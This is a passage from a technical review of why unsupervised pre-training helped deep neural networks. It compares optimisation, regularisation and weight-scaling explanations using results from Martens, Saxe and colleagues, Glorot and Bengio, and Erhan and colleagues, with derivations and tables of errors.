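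Hinton and Salakhutdinov also varied the learning rate, momentum (a term that carries over part of the previous step) and weight decay, and trained some RBMs for longer. The final results hardly changed. They infer that the exact pre-trained weights don't matter as long as they lie in a good region. This is compatible with either account, since the region could be good because descent is easy there or because its minima generalise better.

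For classifying digits, they claimed that pre-training both made learning faster and reduced overfitting, which allowed them to use a larger network and reach a test error of 1.2%. They fine-tuned with a small learning rate to avoid disturbing the pre-trained weights too much, which is partly why the network stayed near its starting point in that experiment.

### Curvature in place of bad minima

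If pre-training helps because gradient descent is a weak optimiser, a stronger optimiser should work without it. Martens tested this on the same autoencoders. He argued that gradient descent on deep networks usually stalls in long, narrow valleys, and that people mistake these for local minima.

The loss ½(100x² + 0.01y²) has such a valley, with a curvature of 100 across it and 0.01 along it. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 0.02, because the steps across the valley overshoot. At a learning rate of 0.01, x reaches its best value in one step, but y shrinks by only one part in 10,000 per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The loss would then fall so slowly that training would appear to have finished. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature there and reaches the minimum in a single step.

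Martens gives a less artificial example, in which two hidden units have nearly identical weights. The network would benefit if they became different, but the loss barely changes when one moves a little one way and the other moves the opposite way. The slope in this direction is almost zero, so gradient descent leaves the units nearly identical. The curvature is also almost zero, so a method that divides the slope by the curvature takes a large step and separates them.

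Newton's method in its plain form is out of the question for networks of this size. The curves autoencoder has about 840,000 weights, and a table of curvatures for every pair of them would have about 700 billion entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids the table. It needs only the product of the curvature matrix with a chosen direction d, which one can estimate from two slopes:

Hd ≈ [∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)]/ε

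Here θ stands for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its slope and ε for a small number. Martens used an exact version of this calculation, with an approximation to the curvature that is never negative. The conjugate gradient method then combines many such products into one good step. A damping term, which the method adjusts during training, keeps the step within the region where the approximation holds.

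The table gives average squared reconstruction errors on the training and test sets. Martens produced the first column by running the 2006 method for far longer than Hinton and Salakhutdinov did.

| Images | Pre-trained, 2006 fine-tuning | Random start, Hessian-free | Pre-trained, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.74 train, 0.82 test | 0.11 train, 0.20 test | 0.10 train, 0.21 test |
| Digits | 2.31 train, 2.72 test | 1.64 train, 2.78 test | 1.63 train, 2.46 test |
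| Digits, with a weight penalty | 2.07 train, 2.61 test | 1.75 train, 2.55 test | 1.60 train, 2.28 test |

On the curves data, the stronger optimiser started from random weights and cut training error to about a seventh of the value reached earlier with pre-training. Adding pre-training to it made almost no difference. The optimisation account implies this result for a problem where underfitting is the only difficulty.

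On the digits, by contrast, the two starts reached practically the same training error under Hessian-free optimisation with no weight penalty (1.64 and 1.63), but the pre-trained network had a clearly lower test error (2.46 against 2.78). The random start fitted the training set much better than the 2006 method had but did slightly worse on the test set, so better optimisation alone did not help on new digits. Pre-training still had a benefit after Martens had removed the optimisation problem, and that benefit looks like regularisation.

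Martens stopped the digit runs when they began to overfit, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Without early stopping, the random start reached a training error of 1.40. He could not reproduce the 2006 pre-training result on face images, so there is no direct comparison for them. He concluded that pre-training still improved speed and generalisation but no longer did much to reduce underfitting. He suggested that it helps simpler optimisers by placing the weights where the curvature is less extreme.

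### An exact solution for linear networks

Experiments like these show that pre-training speeds up learning, but not exactly why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out the reason in a case simple enough to solve. Their networks have no sigmoids, so the output is y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but gradient descent still has to adjust two matrices that depend on each other.

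If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlations between inputs and desired outputs fully describe the task. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into modes. Each mode links one direction in input space to one direction in output space, with a strength s. In a task about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

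If the starting weights line up with these modes, the modes do not interfere with one another. Each then comes down to two numbers: a, the weight from the input direction to the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output direction. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. Gradient descent with small steps on the squared error gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The mutual dependence of the layers is visible in the factors in front of the brackets. The first layer learns at a speed proportional to the weight in the second, and the second at a speed proportional to the weight in the first. If both are tiny, neither moves much, however large the error.

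Now let u = ab be the strength of the mode in the network so far. By the product rule,

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

Small random weights tend to be about equally large in both layers, so take a = b. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

To find how long u takes to get from u₀ to u_f, put everything that contains u on one side and integrate. Since 1/[u(s − u)] equals (1/s)[1/u + 1/(s − u)], the integral is a difference of logarithms:

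t = (τ/2s) ln[u_f(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u_f))]

A network that starts at u₀ = 0.001 takes t = 5.75τ to learn 99% of a mode of strength s = 1, because the logarithm is ln 98,901 = 11.50. If it starts at u₀ = 0.5, the logarithm is ln 99 = 4.60 and t = 2.30τ, so the better start cuts the time by 60%. The whole difference is the 3.45τ that the network needs to get from 0.001 to 0.5. Getting from 0.001 to 0.1 takes 2.35τ of that, and the error barely falls during this time.

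Weak modes take much longer to learn because s appears in the denominator. With s = 0.1, learning 99% of the mode takes 46τ starting from u₀ = 0.001 and 23τ starting from u₀ = 0.05.

The starting point matters much more in deeper networks. Saxe and colleagues also solved the limit of infinitely many layers, with the learning rate set as high as each depth allows. In that limit, learning takes longer than with one hidden layer, by an amount proportional to s/u₀ − s/u_f. For s = 1 and u_f = 0.99, starting from u₀ = 0.5 instead of 0.001 makes learning 2.5 times as fast with one hidden layer, and about 180 times as fast in the infinitely deep limit. (These speedups are measured in iterations, and each iteration also takes longer in a deeper network.) This agrees well with the autoencoder results, where pre-training was useful for the shallow network but necessary for the deep one.

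### When the inputs line up with the task

Pre-training can supply a large u₀, but only for some tasks. Suppose we pre-train the linear network as an autoencoder. It learns the principal components of the inputs, which are the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary, ordered from most to least variation. After pre-training, the first layer maps each principal component to its own direction in the hidden layer, with a strength close to 1.

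Fine-tuning benefits fully from pre-training if the principal components of the inputs are also the input directions of the task's modes. Each mode then starts with a substantial strength and doesn't interfere with the others. If the directions differ, the pre-trained weights mix the modes, and the simple solution no longer applies. Saxe and colleagues write this condition for successful pre-training as Q = V, where the columns of Q are the principal components and those of V are the task's input directions. To check it on a data set, one computes V′ΣV, where Σ holds the correlations between the inputs, and sees whether the result is close to diagonal.

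For example, if two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their principal components are their sum and their difference. If the label is the difference, the condition holds exactly, and V′ΣV is diagonal, with entries 0.2 and 1.8. If the label is the first input, the task's main input direction is proportional to (1, 0.8), which is not a principal component. The condition then fails, because the off-diagonal entries of V′ΣV are 0.18, nearly as large as the smaller of the diagonal entries, 1.78 and 0.22.

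This is a precise version of an assumption that the basin account also needs, that the structure of the inputs is relevant to the labels. In the basin account that relevance explains why the minimum reached after pre-training generalises better, but here it explains why descent is fast.

On MNIST, Saxe and colleagues found that the matrix was approximately diagonal. They then trained five-layer linear networks with 200 units in each hidden layer. The pre-trained network learned faster than one with small random weights, even counting the time spent on pre-training. However, the random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which made them a weak baseline. They also tested random weights scaled to preserve the size of the error signal as it passed back through the layers. Learning time still grew with depth, unlike with pre-training, although the difference was modest at around six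 layers. Random orthogonal weights, which belong with the conditioning account, did just as well as pre-training.

### Faster, but not to a better minimum

A linear network trained for long enough reaches the same training error from a random start as from a pre-trained one, because every minimum of the loss is global, a result that Saxe and colleagues take from Baldi and Hornik (1989). The other points where the slope is zero are saddle points, where the loss falls in at least one direction.

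The two-weight example in the discussion of the basin account, with the loss (1 − ab)², is this system with s = 1. It has two basins, one where a + b > 0 and one where a + b < 0, but the trained network computes the same function in both. A linear network can therefore have separate basins without any of the consequences that Erhan and colleagues attribute to them.

Saxe and colleagues believe that the limit also applies to nonlinear networks. In the studies they reviewed, including Martens's, networks with well-scaled random starts and a strong optimiser could match the final training error of pre-trained networks if trained to convergence. The optimisation advantage of pre-training was then "purely one of convergence speed". They treat better generalisation as a separate benefit, which their analysis does not cover.

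Training speed can still determine the final error when training time is limited. After 3τ, a mode with s = 1 reaches a strength of 0.29 if it started at 0.001, and 0.998 if it started at 0.5. Someone who stopped both runs then would report a large difference in training error and might well blame a local minimum, because the plateau near a = b = 0 would look just like one. Much of the early evidence for poor minima could have come from such plateaus, as Martens also suspected.

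It is uncertain how far the linear results apply to nonlinear networks. In one task, a network with tanh units (an S-shaped function like the sigmoid, but running from −1 to 1) followed the predicted learning curves reasonably well. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match probably depends on the task, and that the linear solutions should become less accurate once the weights grow and the units leave their nearly linear range. On the basin account, this is also when networks become confined to different basins. The linear theory is therefore most reliable before the effect described by Erhan and colleagues would begin, so we can't use it to test whether that effect occurs.

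The claim that the starting weights affect only the speed of training also assumes enough data to determine a single best solution. When there are fewer examples than input variables, many linear maps fit the training set perfectly, and the starting weights can determine which one the network learns, as they did in the diagonal networks of Anguita and colleagues. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge* (2023) examines how training first on a different data distribution affects later generalisation in a related case, matrix completion, where a deep linear network fills in the missing entries of a table.

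### Starts that already contain knowledge

The 2013 solution requires starting weights that line up with the task, which is rarely true in practice. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact solution for networks with one hidden layer and a much wider range of starting weights, including those left over from an earlier task. This solution still requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and balanced starting weights in the two layers, meaning that W₁W₁′ = W₂′W₂. It also shows why the 2013 solution worked so well for small random weights. Such weights line up with the task before they grow much, so the 2013 assumption soon becomes nearly true.

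Braun and colleagues prove that under these conditions, apart from some exceptional starting weights, the network always reaches the global minimum and ends with the same similarities between its hidden responses to different inputs. Prior knowledge changes the route and the time taken, but has no effect on the final network. This strengthens the conclusion that the benefit is speed, at least in this setting.

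The same work weakens the case that pre-training is special, because it shows that fast learning does not require features learned from the data. Braun and colleagues found random initialisations, with large but balanced weights and no information about the task, from which learning is fast and exponential, without the long plateau. Networks that start this way develop the same hidden structure as networks that start from small random weights.

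Prior knowledge can also hinder learning. Suppose that pre-training has left a = 1 and b = −1, so that ab = −1, and the new task requires ab = 1. According to the equations, both weights move towards zero at the same speed and converge to the saddle point a = b = 0, so the network never learns the task. This starting point lies exactly on the boundary between the two basins. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) discusses this case as reversal learning. In simulations, rounding errors eventually push the weights off the boundary, but only after a very long time. If the two weights differ in magnitude, for example with a = 1.1 and b = −1, they miss the saddle point and the network learns the task.

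Dominé and colleagues mainly study the difference in size between the layers. They measure it by a number λ, defined by W₂′W₂ − W₁W₁′ = λI, where I is the identity matrix. For a single mode, λ = b² − a². When λ is zero, the strengths of the modes follow the S-shaped curve of the 2013 solution, and strong modes are learned first. When λ is very large, whether positive or negative, all modes approach their final strengths exponentially at the same rate, |λ|/τ. With λ = 10, a mode of strength 1 takes about 0.46τ to get from near zero to 99% of that strength, compared with 5.75τ from the small balanced start. Part of this gain would disappear in real training, because with λ = 10 the loss is about five times as sharply curved at the minimum, so the largest stable learning rate is about a fifth as large.

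Dominé and colleagues also tried changing the balance between the layers after pre-training and before fine-tuning. Two-layer linear networks fine-tuned faster and performed better when the second layer was made larger relative to the first, and did worse as λ approached zero. These models are small, and the paper leaves practical networks to later work. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) takes a step towards them by using linear modules with known solutions to build a theory of networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged. If rescaling the layers changes how well the same pre-trained features work, some of the benefit credited to the features may come from the size of the weights.

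## The conditioning account: better-scaled weights and better units

According to the conditioning account, pre-training looked good because the networks it was compared with were poorly set up. Before 2010, most researchers drew starting weights from a range that was too narrow for deep networks, and many used sigmoid units, which easily get stuck at one end of their output range. Pre-training happened to produce larger weights and units that still responded to their inputs. If it helped only in this way, better-scaled random weights or a better kind of unit should work just as well without training on unlabelled images.

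### How signals shrink

A unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose that a unit has n inputs, each with variance v, and that the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance Var[W]. The total then has variance n × Var[W] × v. The unit also multiplies small changes in the total by the slope of its function, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by

n × Var[W] × slope²

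Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out this factor for the usual random initialisation, which Erhan and colleagues also used. It draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n), so n × Var[W] is 1/3 at any width. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 near zero, so a tanh layer passes on a third of the variance. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a sigmoid layer passes on at most 1/48.

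If all layers have the same width, the error signal shrinks by the same factor per layer on its way down. Glorot and Bengio proposed a wider range for the initial weights, ±√6/√(n + m), where n and m are the widths of the two layers that the weights connect. They called this normalised initialisation. Between layers of 1,000 units, it gives ±0.055 instead of ±0.032. The table shows what the formula implies for a signal whose variance starts at 1.

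| Starting weights and unit | Factor per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, sigmoid | 0.021 | 0.000000004 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Standard, tanh | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| Normalised, tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised × 1.5, tanh | 2.25 | 58 | 3,300 |

The last row can't happen in a real tanh network, because the outputs never go beyond ±1. Instead, the units end up on the flat parts of the curve, where small changes in the input hardly affect the output.

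Glorot and Bengio measured how much each layer in real tanh networks scales small changes in its input at the start of training. The average factor was about 0.8 with normalised weights and 0.5 with standard ones. They also found, unexpectedly, that the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is about the same in every layer. This slope is the product of the signal coming up and the error signal coming down. In a tanh network, the signal coming up is weakest at the top and the error signal is weakest at the bottom, so the two effects roughly cancel. A poorly scaled start therefore slows down all the layers at first, not only the lowest ones.

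### Why sigmoid units get stuck

A further problem with sigmoid units is that their slope is almost zero at both ends of their range, so a unit whose output is close to 0 passes almost no error signal to the layers below.

Glorot and Bengio saw this happen in a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, trained to recognise geometric shapes. The outputs of the top hidden layer soon fell to nearly 0 and stayed there until about the 100th epoch. A network with five hidden layers never recovered.

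In their explanation, the output layer adds its own biases to a weighted sum of the top hidden layer's outputs, and these biases quickly adjust to how common each class is. The hidden outputs are at first arbitrary functions of the image, so they only add noise to the prediction, and gradient descent reduces the noise by pushing them towards 0. A sigmoid is flat where its output is near 0, so the lower layers stop receiving the error signal they need to learn better features. Tanh units avoid this because their slope is greatest at 0.

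Sigmoid networks pre-trained as RBMs did not get stuck in this way. That seems to support the conditioning account, but Glorot and Bengio suggest an explanation based on good features rather than scale. They think that the lower layers of a pre-trained network already compute something useful for the task, so gradient descent does not push the layer above towards zero and saturate it. But tanh units avoid this particular failure without any pre-training.

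### What better scaling achieved

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units on four image tasks, and chose the learning rate for each by validation error. Shapeset has an unlimited supply of generated images of geometric shapes, in nine classes. CIFAR-10 and Small-ImageNet consist of small photographs in ten classes. The softsign, a/(1 + |a|), resembles tanh but flattens more gradually. The table gives test errors for networks with five hidden layers.

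| Unit and start | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, standard | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh, standard | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, normalised | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign, standard | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign, normalised | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.8% | 68.13% |

Normalised weights cut the tanh network's errors by over 40% on Shapeset, but on MNIST they removed only 12 errors in 10,000 images, well within the margin of chance. Every Shapeset example is new, so whatever helps gradient descent also lowers test error. Networks of this size fit the MNIST training set almost perfectly, so better scaling could help much less there.

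Glorot and Bengio conclude that keeping signals and gradients at a steady size removes "a good part of the discrepancy" between networks with and without pre-training. That wording is fair, because their best MNIST error, 1.64%, is still above the 1.37% that Erhan and colleagues got from pre-trained networks with only two hidden layers.

### Redrawing the weights from a histogram

Erhan and colleagues tested the conditioning account directly. They pre-trained networks on MNIST with denoising autoencoders and recorded separate histograms of the weights and biases in each layer. They then drew each new weight and bias independently from the matching histogram and fine-tuned from there. The new weights had the same sizes and spread as the pre-trained ones, but did not form stroke detectors or any other feature.

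| Hidden layers | Uniform random start | Redrawn from histogram | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 ± 0.07% | 1.94 ± 0.09% | 1.41 ± 0.07% |
| 2 | 1.77 ± 0.10% | 1.69 ± 0.11% | 1.37 ± 0.09% |

The figures are means and standard deviations of test error over random seeds. With two hidden layers, pre-training lowered the error by 0.40 points. The redrawn weights lowered it by 0.08 points, a difference that Erhan and colleagues call not significant. With one hidden layer, the redrawn weights did worse than the ordinary random start. The size and spread of the weights therefore cannot explain the benefit of pre-training in these networks.

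The test is limited partly because it covers only networks with one or two hidden layers, whereas poor scaling does most damage in deeper ones. Erhan and colleagues also point out that pre-trained weights have a fat-tailed distribution, with more very large values than usual, and that drawing weights independently from it might do harm.

More importantly, redrawing the weights removes both what the network has learned about digits and any arrangement of the weights that merely helps signals to get through. Take a unit with four inputs, each either +1 or −1. Inputs 1 and 2 are always equal, as neighbouring pixels often are, and so are inputs 3 and 4, but the two pairs vary independently. With weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the unit's weighted sum has variance 8. Rearranging them as (1, −1, 1, −1) leaves their histogram unchanged, but the sum is then always 0 and the unit transmits nothing. Four of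 the six ways to arrange two weights of 1 and two of −1 have this effect.

### Random orthogonal weights

A weight matrix can help signals pass through a network without containing any information about the data. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe and colleagues used random orthogonal matrices, which satisfy W′W = I. Multiplying a signal by such a matrix rotates or reflects it but doesn't change its length, so the signal can pass through any number of linear layers without shrinking or growing.

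Independent random weights, even when well scaled, preserve length only on average. Suppose a layer multiplies lengths by 1.4 in one direction and by 0.2 in another. The squared factors average (1.96 + 0.04)/2 = 1, so the layer preserves squared length on average. If three such layers stretch and shrink the same directions, an error signal in the second direction shrinks to 0.008 of its original size. Saxe and colleagues computed this effect for products of large random matrices. As the number of layers grows, signals in a few directions are strongly amplified, while those in most other directions almost vanish.

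This would explain why, in their linear networks, only the scaled random weights trained more slowly as depth increased. The tests on MNIST went up to 100 layers, with the best learning rate chosen at each depth. The curves for orthogonal and pre-trained initial weights were indistinguishable throughout, even though the orthogonal weights were set without using any digit images.

Given this result, a network that does worse on the histogram test, after its weights are redrawn, has not necessarily lost anything it learned from the data. Each entry of a large random orthogonal matrix, taken alone, looks like a draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/N, where N is the width. Redrawing all the entries independently would therefore produce the scaled random matrix that trained more slowly. An orthogonal start would fail a histogram test of training speed even though it contains nothing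 learned from data.

However, this effect is too small to account for Erhan and colleagues' results. In Saxe and colleagues' experiments, the advantage over scaled random weights was modest at about six layers. Erhan and colleagues found that pre-training lowered test error from 1.81% to 1.41% even in networks with a single hidden layer, where signals have little depth over which to fade. Saxe and colleagues also showed only that orthogonal weights matched pre-training in how quickly training error fell. In a linear network with enough data, every starting point leads to the same function, so this experiment could not have revealed a difference in generalisation.

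Saxe and colleagues also examined tanh networks with 100 layers of orthogonal weights, each multiplied by a constant gain. With a gain of 1, signals in a substantial share of directions kept a reasonable size through every layer. With a lower gain, signals died away. These calculations show that orthogonal weights could also make nonlinear networks easier to train. They describe the network before training, so they don't show whether the trained networks would make fewer test errors.

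### Shuffling the weights of modern networks

Several recent papers repeat the histogram test on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The network trains first on abstract data generated by simple procedures, then on the real task. Like other modern pre-training, this differs from the 2006 method, but the question about the starting weights is the same.

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), researchers shuffled the weights of small transformers within each layer before fine-tuning. This greatly reduced performance on addition and a retrieval task. The networks kept more of the benefit of pre-training on sorting and language modelling, so the size of the weights seems to explain part of the benefit on those tasks. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which averages results over 10 seeds, shuffling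 removed the whole benefit on every task except sorting. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) found that shuffling also removed the benefit for image classifiers.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares shuffled weights with fresh Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance in each block. Both did somewhat better than an ordinary random start, but neither came close to the nearly perfect accuracy of the intact weights.

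The best evidence on the other side comes from an older paper. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) took only the mean and standard deviation of each block of weights from networks pre-trained on simple artificial tasks. On two language tasks, random weights with these statistics gave more than 70% of the benefit of the artificial pre-training, and on average 39% of the benefit of pre-training on natural text. Much of this gain depended on the layer normalisation in front of the attention layers. Its weights rescale signals, so their average value alone can preserve much of the effect pre-training had on them.

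The share that scale explains thus varies widely from task to task. The loophole in the histogram test also applies to shuffling, but it is probably smaller in transformers. They have normalisation layers and connections that carry signals past each layer unchanged, so signals get through even when the weights are disordered.

### Deep networks without pre-training

By 2013, several groups had trained deep networks successfully from random weights. This is the most familiar argument that pre-training had only made up for bad training practice. Whether this argument also explains the lower test error of pre-trained networks depends on what each group changed and measured.

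Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, returned to the deep autoencoders that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had been unable to train without pre-training. They connected each unit to only 15 randomly chosen units in the layer below, with weights drawn from a normal distribution of variance 1. They also used strong momentum, which builds up steps in a consistent direction and so speeds progress along the valleys that Martens had blamed for slow training. In their best runs, the share of the previous step carried over rose to between 99% and 99.9%. The table shows squared reconstruction errors on the training set.

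| Images | No momentum | Best momentum | Hessian-free, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.11 |
| Digits | 2.1 | 0.73 | 1.40 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 12.0 |

The Hessian-free results included a weight penalty, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable. An improved version that did not apply the penalty at the end of training did slightly better than momentum on all three data sets.

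Doubling all the starting weights raised the error only from 0.074 to 0.083, but halving them raised it to 16, more than 200 times the original error. The formula for signal variance may explain this. With 15 inputs, a weight variance of 1 and a slope of at most 1/4, each layer multiplies the signal variance by at most 15/16. Halving the weights lowers this limit to 15/64, so less than a millionth of the signal variance remains after ten layers.

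This is the clearest evidence that poor scaling could by itself make a deep network untrainable. But Sutskever and colleagues reported only training errors, because they were studying optimisation, and they did not compare their networks with pre-trained ones. They showed that the training difficulty could be removed, but did not test whether pre-training improves generalisation. On the digit autoencoder, Martens had already found that pre-training lowered test error even when training error was the same.

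In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) did measure test error. They trained fully connected networks with two to nine hidden layers on MNIST, using plain gradient descent and no pre-training. The best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, and made 35 errors on the 10,000 test images, or 0.35%. The best published result until then was 0.39%, from a convolutional network with unsupervised pre-training. A graphics card made the experiment possible, but the best network still took 114.5 hours to train.

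Their starting weights, all between −0.05 and 0.05, were well scaled for their units, which used a stretched form of tanh with a slope of 1.14 at zero. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, the variance factor is 1,000 × 0.05²/3 × 1.14² ≈ 1.09, close to the ideal value of 1. Their network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units trained without difficulty and reached a test error of 0.44%, whereas Erhan and colleagues could not effectively train five sigmoid layers from random weights.

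But Cireşan and colleagues also changed the data. Before every pass, they randomly rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credit this nearly endless supply of examples for the good generalisation of such large networks. The distortions also train the network to treat a slightly slanted 4 as a 4. The experiment shows that a network can reach excellent test error without pre-training, but it used distorted images as a source of regularisation in place of pre-training. It did not include a pre-trained network of the same design trained on the same distorted images, so it cannot show whether pre-training would have helped further.

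### Rectified units, with and without pre-training

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) made a matched comparison in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, which studied rectified linear units. These output max(0, a), where a is the unit's total input. When a unit is on, its slope is 1 however large a is, so error signals do not fade as they pass through it. About half of the units are off at the start of training, and which ones are on varies from image to image.

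They trained rectifier, tanh and softplus networks, both from random weights and after pre-training with denoising autoencoders. Softplus, log(1 + eᵃ), is a smooth version of the rectifier. Most networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They used four image datasets: MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training examples each; NORB, with 233,172 training images of toys on cluttered backgrounds; and NISTP, with about 82 million training examples of distorted handwritten characters.

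| Unit | Start | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | Random | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Rectifier | Pre-trained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |
| Tanh | Random | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Tanh | Pre-trained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Softplus | Random | 1.77% | 53.20% | 35.48% | 17.68% |
| Softplus | Pre-trained | 1.17% | 49.52% | 33.27% | 19.19% |

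Glorot and colleagues conclude that pre-training hardly improves rectifier networks. They are clearly right about the two larger data sets, where the results also strongly support the conditioning account. On those data sets, replacing tanh units with rectifiers lowered test error more than pre-training the tanh network did, and pre-training the rectifier network did not lower it further.

The case is less clear on the two smaller datasets. Pre-training lowered the rectifier network's error by 0.23 points on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but both are about half the gains for tanh rather than zero. On MNIST, the error rates for the three kinds of unit differed by up to 0.34 points without pre-training and by at most 0.04 with it. Pre-training therefore made up for poor units, as the conditioning account predicts, but it also lowered the error for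 all three below the best result from a random start.

Glorot and colleagues then varied how many NORB images had labels, but still pre-trained on all of them. With few labels, pre-training helped rectifier networks a great deal. The advantage shrank as labels were added and disappeared when every image had a label, whereas tanh networks benefited throughout. If pre-training only corrected the scale of the weights or the faults of the units, its benefit to rectifier networks should not have depended so strongly on the number of labels.

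Pre-training gave a similar result on a text task, predicting star ratings from restaurant reviews, with 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. A rectifier network with three hidden layers had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.746 stars with pre-training and at best 0.833 without it. Some of the gain may come from the extra data, because, unlike in the MNIST experiments, only the pre-trained network had seen the unlabelled reviews.

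## Does pre-training lower training error, or only test error?

When labelled data are limited, the optimisation account predicts that pre-training will improve the fit to the training set, whereas the basin account predicts that the fit will be no better and may be worse. The group that ran the main experiments changed its emphasis as results came in. *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Erhan, Manzagol and colleagues, 2009) reported that pre-training helped optimisation and also acted as a regulariser. A year later, in the short conference version of their next study, Erhan and colleagues wrote that pre-training appears to play "predominantly a regularization role".

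### How the experiments worked

The 2010 study compared stacks of RBMs, stacks of denoising autoencoders and ordinary networks started from random weights. Each network had one to five hidden layers of equal width. Erhan and colleagues used MNIST and a simpler version of Shapeset than Glorot and Bengio used. Its 10×10-pixel images each show a triangle or a square, varying in size, orientation and shade of grey. It has 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

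To choose the settings for most of the MNIST experiments, they searched combinations of the values below, with ten random seeds.

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | 400, 800, 1,200 |
| Learning rate with labels | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Strength of weight decay | 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning rate in pre-training | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Share of inputs corrupted | 0%, 10%, 25%, 40% |
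| Tied weights | yes, no |

Only the top three settings apply to randomly initialised networks, which gives 60 combinations. A stack of denoising autoencoders has 2,400, so the pre-trained networks were tuned more thoroughly. However, Erhan and colleagues then trained up to 400 networks from new seeds with the chosen settings and measured their error on separate test images. A score that was high in the search only by luck would not have carried over.

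### Depth and random seeds

On MNIST, test error kept falling as layers were added, up to four, when networks were pre-trained, but rose beyond two layers when training started from random weights. The gain from pre-training therefore grew with depth.

Pre-training also made the outcome depend less on the random seed. Among pre-trained networks, the spread of test errors stayed about the same up to four layers, and the number of bad outliers grew slowly. Among randomly initialised networks, both grew sharply beyond two layers. Erhan and colleagues conclude that extra depth makes a randomly initialised network more likely to end at a poor apparent local minimum.

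This result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because "poor" here refers to test error. A network may do badly on new images because gradient descent stalled before the network had fitted the training images, or because the network fitted them in a way that doesn't generalise. Telling these cases apart requires both the training error and the test error.

### Test loss at the same training loss

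Erhan and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on MNIST. At each depth they started 400 networks from pre-trained weights and 400 from random weights, recorded the training and test loss after every pass through the data, and plotted one against the other.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a randomly initialised network has a test loss of 0.09 when its training loss reaches 0.03. If pre-training only made descent faster, or let it go further, a pre-trained network would also have a test loss of about 0.09 at that point. It would get there sooner and might then reach lower values of both. If its test loss is 0.07 instead, it has found a different solution that fits the training images equally well and new images better. The comparison also doesn't depend on how long each network trains.

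At the same training loss, the pre-trained networks consistently had lower test loss than the randomly initialised ones. With two and three hidden layers, they also ended with higher training loss. This is the study's best evidence that pre-training works as a regulariser. Martens's digit autoencoders later gave a similar result with a much stronger optimiser.

The losses depend on confidence as well as correctness. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on that image. At a probability of 0.9999 the loss is a hundred times smaller, although the network was already right. When the network gets an image wrong, extra confidence raises the loss. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2. A network could thus have a lower training loss and a higher test loss just because it is more confident about everything.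 That can't be the whole explanation here, since the pre-trained networks also misclassified fewer test images (1.37% against 1.77% with two hidden layers).

A more basic problem is that training loss is a poor measure of how well the lower layers are trained, since the top two layers can fit the training set by themselves. Suppose pre-training helps because it gives the lower layers good features that gradient descent from random weights fails to find. Most people would call that an optimisation failure, yet it would show up only in the test error. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that pre-training helps by lowering the training loss, but not against the broader idea that lower layers are hard to train.

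### Narrow layers and wide ones

A regulariser can harm a network that is too small for its task, whereas an aid to optimisation should not hurt at any width. Erhan and colleagues tested this by training networks with one to three hidden layers of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 units each.

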